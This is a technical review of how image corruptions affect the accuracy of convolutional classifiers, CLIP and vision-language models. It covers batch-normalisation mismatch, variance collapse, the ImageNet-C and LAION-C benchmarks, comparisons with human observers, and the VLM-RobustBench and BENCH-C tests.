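Many convolutional networks rescale the numbers that pass between layers, a step called batch normalisation. For each filter, the network replaces an output *a* with

γ(*a* − *m*)/√(*v* + ε) + β

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the filter's outputs, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, *m* and *v* come from the current batch of images, and the software keeps a running average of each. In use, the network applies these stored averages to every image. The crop-disease classifier stores 6,208 such numbers.

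Degradation changes the actual mean and variance but not the stored ones. The size of the change is easy to calculate in the first layer, where a filter multiplies neighbouring pixels by its weights *w* and adds up the results:

- Brightening every pixel by *b* shifts the mean by *b* × (sum of *w*).
- Multiplying the contrast by *c* multiplies the standard deviation by *c*.
- Adding independent noise of standard deviation *s* raises the variance by *s*² × (sum of *w*²).

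A filter that detects vertical edges might have three weights of −1, three of 0 and three of +1, so the squares of its weights add up to 6. Noise with a standard deviation of 41 grey levels then adds noise with a standard deviation of √6 × 41, or about 100, to the filter's output. If the output on clean images has a standard deviation of 50, the total standard deviation becomes about 112. After normalisation with the stored values, the outputs are spread 2.2 times as widely as in training, and the later layers have to process values that were rare during training.

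Brightening does not affect this filter's output, because its weights add up to zero. But if a filter's weights add up to 1, brightening the image by 50 grey levels raises its mean output by 50, which is one standard deviation if the stored standard deviation is 50. Such shifts may be one reason brightening harmed the crop-disease classifier more than blur did, though Mandal and colleagues did not measure them.

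This mechanism is a mismatch between training and use. Training on degraded images would change the stored averages, and some test-time adaptation methods recompute them from the images in use. For a uniform change of brightness or contrast, the right averages completely undo the effect on the first layer, provided that no pixel values have been clipped or rounded. They cannot remove noise, which in the edge-filter example makes up about 80% of the variance both before and after rescaling. The calculation does not show how many wrong answers the shifted values cause.

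Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation instead, which calculates the mean and variance from the current image's values. They have no stored averages that a degraded image could fail to match, but their weights are still fitted to the training images.

### Embeddings that become too similar

CLIP turns an image into a vector called an embedding and scales it to unit length. It does the same with a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", then picks the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. Accurate classification requires images of different classes to have clearly different embeddings.

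Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how corruption affects these differences. They calculated the between-class variance (the average squared distance from each class's mean embedding to the overall mean) and the within-class variance (the average squared distance from each image's embedding to its class mean). Both shrank as severity rose, for all 15 types of corruption, so embeddings became more alike both within and between classes, which they call variance collapse. Across 76 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C, the correlation between accuracy and between-class variance was 0.98.

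Their explanation is that the encoder represents the corruption along with the objects. Because the embedding has a fixed length, a larger share for the corruption leaves a smaller share for everything else. In a simplified model with two classes, the variances approach

between-class = *M* / (*M* + *d* + *s*²*D* + *s*²*n*)

within-class = (*d* + *s*²*n*) / (*M* + *d* + *s*²*D* + *s*²*n*)

where *M* is the strength of the features that separate the classes, *d* the strength of irrelevant features such as the background, and *s* the severity. *D* is the strength of changes that the corruption makes to every image in the same way, and *n* the strength of its random changes.

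Suppose *M* = 20, *d* = 60, *D* = 60 and *n* = 20. On clean images (*s* = 0), the between-class variance is 20/80 = 0.25 and the within-class variance is 0.75. These fall to 0.125 and 0.5 at *s* = 1, and to 0.05 and 0.35 at *s* = 2. *M* remains 20 throughout, so the class features are diluted but still present.

The shared change *D* shrinks both variances by the same factor, so it does not make the classes overlap more. It can still cause errors, because CLIP compares each image with fixed text embeddings, and a shift common to all images may move them closer to the wrong text. The random changes *n* increase the overlap because they add to the differences within a class but not to those between classes. In the model, corruption leaves *M* unchanged, but in practice strong blur can erase the features that distinguish two classes.

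The correlation does not prove that variance collapse causes the errors, since more severe corruption could cause both. Bao and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening on the variance. They adjusted the layer-normalisation weights during use to increase the between-class variance, estimating the classes from CLIP's own predictions. They also updated the text embeddings. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, average accuracy at the highest severity rose from 39.6% to 47.0%. *Uniformity First* (2025) also finds that embeddings collapse under corruption, and that how evenly they are spread matters especially for corrupted images.

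A lack of degraded training images is a less convincing explanation here than for the older networks. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web, which must have included many dark, blurred and compressed pictures. The training objective may be partly responsible, because it rewards an encoder for representing whatever a caption might mention, which can include fog or darkness as well as the object. Even so, Bao and colleagues achieved their improvement without a new architecture or retraining from scratch, so adjusting the existing method can solve at least part of the problem.

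## Tests of image classifiers and the comparison with people

ImageNet-C has been the standard robustness test for classifiers since 2019, and Bao and colleagues used it to test CLIP. Its scores measure how often a network fails on corrupted images, but not whether those images were still recognisable. Researchers check this by comparing networks with people or by retraining networks on the test's own distortions.

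### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
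| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG |

Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions. The software varies some effects between images, so each picture gets different fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the purpose is to test how networks perform on degradations that are new to them.

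The score for each corruption compares a network with AlexNet, the contest winner of 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 92% and 98%. The network's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5%. In the original tests, ResNet-50 had corruption errors of 57% for brightness, 66% for fog and 89% for frosted glass, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%.

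A network can get a good score by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Counting only the network's first answer, that error was 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. If the network in the fog example were ResNet-50, its relative score would be (250 − 5 × 23.9)/(400 − 5 × 43.5), or 71.5%. By this measure, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50 and may even have declined. VGG-11, another network from those years, made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but more on pixelated ones.

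Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes each corruption's weight in the score depend on how many errors AlexNet made on it.

### Early comparisons with people

If people can recognise a degraded image, it must still contain enough information to identify what it shows. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Each photograph appeared first with the heaviest blur or noise and then in clearer versions until the person chose the right breed, so nobody could rely on remembering a clear version. The researchers tested three networks in the same way.

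People and networks did about equally well on clear photographs, but people did much better on degraded ones. Retraining the networks on blurred or noisy images narrowed the gap but did not close it, although the researchers had set aside only 25 training photographs per breed. On heavily degraded images, people's mistakes and the networks' mistakes were only weakly correlated.

Four years later, the best networks had largely caught up with people in accuracy. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 networks on the same images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, since most networks process an image only once. They then chose one of 16 categories.

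The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including those with noise and low contrast. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and images that look blurred because they lack fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people might have done better with more time.

### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not contain

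Many newer networks learn from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a 400-million-image version of the collection and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Training on this collection exposes a network to such degradations, so a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that the network can handle new ones.

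Networks trained on computer-generated pictures, which generally lack these defects, provide further evidence. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 80.1% on clean images and 56.3% under shot noise, while one trained on generated pictures scored 42.9% and 5.1%. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways, so the missing noise may not explain the whole difference. Training on degraded images doesn't guarantee robustness either. CLIP, which learned from web images, fell from 68.3% to 44.1%, a slightly larger proportional loss than the ResNet-50 trained on photographs had.

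Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. They applied each at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images.

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
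- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares in a 14×14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

To check that these distortions were less familiar than ImageNet-C's, Li and colleagues compared image features from a CLIP encoder. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. Networks were also less accurate on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a distortion can lower accuracy simply by destroying information.

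The tests covered 58 classifiers and 19 people. Each person sat in a darkened laboratory, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Each person judged 600 images, 300 from each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities. For classifiers, it gives the highest score in the paper's main results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best classifier |
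|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best classifiers roughly matched the best people on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every classifier at the strongest Vertical Lines setting. On the other three distortions, the best classifiers were far ahead. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because it takes the best of 58 classifiers but the best of only about six people per distortion, though this advantage is too small to explain such large gaps.

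The best classifier overall, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. Two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of the classifiers' advantage may come from the background. At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that classifiers also use what remains of the background, such as the water around a boat. A system that relies on the background could fail when an object appears in an unusual place.

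### How much signal the distortions leave

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to identify the object. To test this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on about two billion LAION images, retrained it on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions, and tested it again on LAION-C. The last column gives the share of the original errors that retraining eliminated.

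| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 89% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 81% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 71% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. Since retraining cannot add information to the test images, most of the original errors must have occurred on images that still contained enough signal. Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% at the strongest Vertical Lines setting, but only from 14.7% to 47.7% at the strongest Mosaic setting. Li and colleagues think the hardest Mosaic and Stickers images may have lost too much information.

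The network could use this signal without a new architecture, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused most of its failures. However, it was trained on exactly the distortions in the test, so the experiment does not show that it could classify images with a seventh distortion. Li and colleagues also expect that it learned to use cues that people do not.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

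Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far their errors coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If each is right on 80% of the images and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is the excess over chance (0.16) divided by the largest possible excess (0.32), which is 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret a κ of 0.5 between equally accurate observers as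 what would result if one copied the other's answers half of the time and otherwise answered independently.

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 between people and classifiers, although one figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. Older networks had a similar range in the 2021 comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

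Part of this result may reflect the difference in accuracy. As Klein and colleagues show, κ cannot be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best classifier scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%. Even if the person also missed every image that the classifier missed, κ would be only 0.03. LAION-C also has only one human answer per image, so it cannot show how consistent people are with one another.

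The 2021 comparison does allow this check, because several people saw the same images. Their errors were more like one another's than like the networks'. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on the five sets where people did better than the best networks, but not on the other 12, where the best networks did better than people.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed these data to see how much of the result was due to chance. The gap between people and networks held up, but many differences between individual networks did not. With 400 images, the uncertainty interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the human–machine gap. They recommend at least 1,000 answers per observer and images on which accuracy is around 75%.

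The networks in the 2021 comparison also tended to fail on the same images, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. As evidence, they found that two networks of different designs trained on the same images made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different images. The training data may therefore explain much of the difference between networks and people.

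### A study in which people kept a larger lead

Shen et al. reported the larger human lead after comparing 21 networks with 7,718 people they recruited online, who gave about 70,000 answers in total. The images had 14 kinds of corruption, nine of which also appear in ImageNet-C. As in the 2021 comparison, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds and people chose one of 16 categories.

Shen et al. base their continuous scale of damage on visual information fidelity, an existing measure that estimates how much of an image's visual information survives, from 1 for an intact image down to 0. They subtract this value from 1, plot accuracy against the result, and take the area under the curve, so that every degree of damage counts equally. By their measurements, ImageNet-C covers only 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Its Gaussian-noise images cover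 almost none of the milder half of the scale.

Their main comparison with people is

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the network's) / (area under the human curve)

A network scores 1 if it is at least as accurate as people at every degree of damage. No network scored 1 for Gaussian noise, although the best three were more accurate than people when the damage exceeded 0.85. The largest gaps between networks and people were for blur. People responded in much the same way to all four kinds of noise in the study, while most networks came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise.

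Shen et al. narrowed the gap between an ordinary ResNet-50 and people by retraining the model on only about 12,000 images. Its human-relative robustness rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for frosted-glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. The remaining deficit therefore does not show that the architecture has a fixed limit.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the networks tested. Many of the networks that Shen et al. tested were versions of ResNet-50, and their CLIP model was one of the smaller ones. ResNet-50 also scored far below the average person on LAION-C, so a LAION-C study limited to such networks would have found a large human lead too.

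The severity scales also matter. Shen et al. give full weight to mild and moderate damage, where people lose accuracy only slowly. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. More of their test therefore covers damage at which people fail too.

Finally, the studies degraded images in different ways. Blur, which people encounter throughout their lives, is the degradation on which they kept their lead in both the 2021 comparison and Shen et al.'s study. LAION-C contains no blur, and its distortions are unfamiliar to both people and networks. Two of them hide most of the object, which favours an observer that can use small visible pieces of the background.

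Li et al.'s participants did worse relative to the networks than Shen et al.'s online participants, and viewing conditions are unlikely to explain the difference. Li et al.'s participants had more than ten times as long to look at each image and sat in a controlled laboratory, which should have helped them.

An older experiment shows how strongly the choice of images can affect such comparisons. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses the experiment, which cropped or shrank pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. The last tiny reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but computer programs' accuracy by only 14. The original researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. When a network's failures determined the crops instead, the network's accuracy dropped by a fairly large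 amount and people's by a small amount.

### Measuring difficulty by human performance

Since equal severities need not be equally difficult, comparisons across corruptions need a common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, define difficulty by how much a distortion lowers human accuracy. They first convert each accuracy *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The score is then

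Δ = (average for distorted images − average for clean images) / (standard deviation for clean images)

For example, if people are right on 90% of clean images and 60% of blurred ones, the converted values are 2.20 and 0.41. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is −3.6. Any other distortion with the same Δ counts as equally difficult, however different it looks.

Xu and colleagues applied this to the human data from the 2021 comparison, which cover 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They used a statistical model to sort the combinations into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately difficult, very difficult, and so difficult that people were guessing. They left out the last group because comparing two observers who are both guessing reveals nothing about how they see.

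They then measured how closely each network's errors matched people's, relative to how closely people's errors matched one another's. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately difficult images but less so on very difficult ones, where the convolutional networks' error consistency with people approached zero under blur and uniform noise. Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, matched people well at both difficulty levels. No network matched people as closely as people matched one another.

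An average over all severities can hide opposite results at different severities. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on texture, which often leads to the same answers as shape until severe distortion removes the fine detail. They caution that the differences between families of networks may come from training rather than architecture.

A scale based on human accuracy measures how difficult images are for people, not how much information they contain. Xu and colleagues describe the most difficult images as lacking enough information for recognition. But some networks in Shen et al.'s study outperformed people on heavily damaged images, so an image that people fail to recognize may still contain enough information.

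### Artificial corruptions and real bad conditions

Software can add the same fog effect to thousands of existing labeled photographs, whereas testing on real fog requires taking new photographs in the right weather and labeling them. Testing on artificial corruptions therefore saves effort, but only if the results also hold for real degraded images.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The researchers took networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on two sets of images. One was Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3, and the other was ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They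 calculated how well a network's score on the artificially corrupted images predicted its score on ACDC.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over all corruptions is a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but that individual corruptions may not be. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong overall correlation for these two datasets. The poor result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and does not imitate sensor noise, headlights or deep shadow. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

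Even the overall correlation of 0.76 accounts for only about 58% of the variation between networks. Some of that 58% may reflect general quality, since a better network tends to score higher on every test. A correlation also does not measure the size of the loss. If every network lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial test would greatly understate the loss in real fog.

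*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of their robustness to natural ones. But the natural changes it tested were differences between collections of unmodified images, not specifically poor image quality.

A more direct approach is to degrade the picture with a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 images made by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures under different lighting and camera settings. The paper warns that robustness on conventional tests may not carry over to these photographs. It reports that training on such photographs, together with ordinary augmentation, improved robustness on conventional tests as well.

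*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes test images taken with 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five automatic exposures of each scene. The amount of light that reaches the sensor varies by a factor of about 2,500. The original version consists of photographs of pictures on a monitor, taken with the room lights on or off. A later version, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, because a glowing screen does not respond to room light as a real object does.

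Photographing a picture of an object introduces its own changes, for example in cropping and resolution. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by comparing several ways of capturing the same 20 pictures.

Photographs of real dark scenes avoid this problem but usually have no clean counterpart. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 543 such photographs from the ExDark collection to study how far into a vision-language model's layers the answer still depends on the image's internal representation. This dependence ended two to three layers earlier than predicted from artificial tests. Either real darkness or a difference in the experimental procedure may explain the gap, and the study could not separate the two without clean versions of the same scenes.

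These studies largely leave real motion blur untested. ACDC groups its images by weather and time of day, and the monitors and prints in ImageNet-ES do not move, so neither shows whether a network that handles artificial motion blur will also handle blur from a moving camera or a passing car.

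## Tests of vision-language models

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model receives a question along with the image, and the wording of the question may reveal the answer. A model asked for the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" without using the image, so getting the same answer after heavy blurring is not evidence of robustness.

Software also changes the images before the model processes them. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, converts the picture into a series of vectors. A small network called the projection turns these into a form that a language model can use to write the answer. Encoders accept different image sizes. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) resized every image to 448×448 pixels for InternVL2.5-8B. Erol explains that Qwen2.5-VL instead cuts a large image into a variable number of tiles.

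Shrinking an image can erase small details that the camera recorded clearly. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) compared models' answers about full photographs with their answers about the same photographs cut into tiles. Some answers were right only with the tiles, so the photographs contained the necessary details, and the models probably lost them when given the full image. Chance explains some of these cases, because between 8 and 37 answers per model were right only with the full photograph.

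### VLM-RobustBench and visual gain

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The benchmark has 49 image alterations, of which 42 have three severities and seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, making 133 settings. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly and leave out the two that reason at length first.

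The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, most of which depend on the image, and 532 harder ones from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects and offers ten options per question. To measure how much the images helped, Saxena and colleagues also asked every question without its image:

visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy without an image

relative corruption error = (accuracy lost under corruption / visual gain) × 100%

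Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 40.0% without images, a visual gain of 48.4 points. The most harmful alteration lowered its accuracy by 33.9 points, to 54.5%. The relative corruption error is 33.9/48.4, or 70%, so the model lost 70% of the benefit of having an image. An error above 100% would mean that the model did better with no image than with an altered one.

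The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Relative corruption error is divided by the visual gain, so a small gain makes it unstable. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points and an average relative corruption error of −6.8%, which means that corruption raised its accuracy, but only by about half a point, or two or three questions.

The table gives the average loss of the nine models on MMBench.

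| Alteration | Strength | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | Strong | 1.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | Weak | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | On/off | 10.1 |
| Top-to-bottom flip | On/off | 10.3 |
| Elastic distortion | Strong | about 25 |
| Sixfold enlargement | Strong | about 31 |

The figure for darkening is uncertain, because a separate breakdown gives 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone, but both figures are well below the loss from weak glass blur. The Qwen and InternVL models lost less than one point under strong JPEG compression. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of weak alterations lowered the score by no more than one point.

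### Why weak changes can do more harm than strong ones

A person would call the darkened picture far worse than the one with weak glass blur, so how severe an alteration looks to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. In 30% of model-alteration pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, accuracy did not consistently fall as the alteration got stronger.

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the way vision transformers divide an image into patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels and disrupt the patterns within patches, whereas darkening and compression leave pixels in place. Some of the results may have other explanations, given how the images were altered.

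The software darkens an image by dividing every pixel value by ten. This leaves about 26 of the 256 grey levels and adds none of the noise of a real night photograph, so the small loss is weak evidence of how the models perform in the dark. Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and the published settings for the three severities differ only in the amount of smoothing. Stronger smoothing may partly hide the scrambling, which would explain why the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the weakest setting but only 4.1 at the strongest.

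Enlarging a picture removes almost no information in itself. Shrinking one to 15% of its width and height removes a great deal, yet it lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points. The much larger loss from enlargement may therefore come from later processing, for example if software crops the image or shrinks it again. Flips and inverted colours can change the right answer, but the answer key stayed the same. A model that correctly answers "left" about a mirrored picture gets no credit if the key lists "right".

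The families also differed in ways that model size does not explain. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and InternVL's by 12.4, but Molmo's by only 5.6 and Qwen's by 5.1. Saxena and colleagues think architecture plays a decisive role, but the families were also trained differently, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons before answering might make up for a poor image by combining the remaining clues. Saxena and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion weights, using both ordinary versions prompted to think step by step and "Thinking" versions that Qwen's developers trained to reason at length. The table shows accuracy on clean images and the average loss of accuracy over all 133 settings. The losses for direct answers are calculated from the published visual gain and relative corruption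 error.

| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | MMBench, loss | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step-by-step prompt | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking version | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct answer | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step-by-step prompt | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking version | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

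Reasoning did not make the models more robust. On MMMU-Pro, altering the images lowered the 8B Thinking version's accuracy more than the direct version's, by up to 23.1 points compared with 9.0. The Thinking version was still more accurate on altered images, at about 46% against 35%. The images had raised the direct version's accuracy by only 11.4 points, so it had little accuracy to lose when they were degraded.

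### Changes in confidence

Corruption can also lower a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* with a test called BENCH-C. They selected 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions that were varied in content and on which corruption made three small models change their answers. They acknowledge that this selection exaggerates how often corruption matters in ordinary use. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities and recorded the probability that each of 13 open models gave to every option.

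Their score starts from the gap between confidence and outcome:

gap = |*c* − *p*|

where *p* is the probability of the chosen option and *c* is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model chooses the right option with a probability of 0.90 for a clean image and 0.55 for a blurred one. The answer is still right, but the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.45. The score falls as the gap grows, and it falls further if the model also becomes more certain, because a confident error is worse than a hesitant one.

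| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −0.516 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 |

Sui and colleagues emphasise the hidden damage to answers that stay right, but this damage was small on average. Ranking the 13 models by the score also gave almost the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy, with no model moving more than two places. Every model lost accuracy on average, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, although Qwen2.5-VL was still the most accurate on corrupted images. In a smaller test of 100 questions, GPT-4o lost 7.6 points.

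*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for many models, accuracy on some tasks can rise when the images get worse. Instability helps to explain this result, because corruption makes answers less stable and some wrong ones will change to the right option by luck. Another possible explanation is that the models perceive some images better when people would consider them poor. In BENCH-C, the scores on questions that a model had first got wrong improved as corruption got stronger, which fits instability better than clearer perception. Saxena and colleagues found average gains of less than half a point from mild alterations and caution that these may be noise.

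### Where the loss arises

A model may answer wrongly because its encoder failed to capture something or because its language model failed to use it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in older open models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA, by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the vectors at each stage. If a probe on the encoder's output can identify an object that the model's written answer gets wrong, the encoder captured the information and a later stage failed to use it.

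Models often gave wrong answers about clean images of similar classes, even when a probe could identify the class from the encoder's vectors. For photographs of dog breeds, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 91.9% of the time and a probe after the projection 88.7%, but the written answers were right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for guessing. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds, so Chandhok and colleagues think it had too few examples to learn to connect the encoder's vectors with the breeds' names. A larger language model helped but did not close the gap between the probes and the written answers.

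The pattern was different when Chandhok and colleagues added noise, blur and snow to photographs of common objects. For LLaVA-NEXT, the accuracy of a probe on the encoder's output fell from 97.3% to 89.7%, and the accuracy of the written answers fell from 94.1% to 87.3%. The encoder's output had therefore become less informative, at least to a simple probe, and the later stages added little to the loss. BLIP-2's written answers did not get worse, but only 38.0% of them had been right on clean images. A language model that leaves much of the encoder's information unused is less affected when that information degrades.

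The language model may still not make the best use of degraded information. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) compares two remedies on questions about everyday scenes. One recovers the encoder's features, and the other adapts how the language model uses them. Under the strongest blur, accuracy was 55.3% with neither, 54.6% with recovery alone, 56.1% with adaptation alone and 56.5% with both. Adaptation generally helped more than recovery across the corruptions tested, but the differences were small.

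### Charts and scientific images

A chart may be useless without its smallest labels, whereas many everyday questions about a picture can be answered from its main objects alone. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions about complex charts, each of which required picking out the false statement from several. The table shows the number of correct answers for clean charts and for some of the ten corruptions at the higher of two strengths.

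| Charts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 68 | 67 |
| Changed contrast | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Gaussian blur | 45 | 54 | 54 |
| Motion blur | 49 | 45 | 77 |

With Gaussian blur, each model answered 22 to 34 fewer of the 100 questions correctly. This is a clear drop, although differences of a few points mean little in a test of this size. All three models sometimes produced a comment that the chart was blurred or a request for a clearer one, but rarely did so for other corruptions. The test did not include people, so it does not show how many of the blurred charts were still readable.

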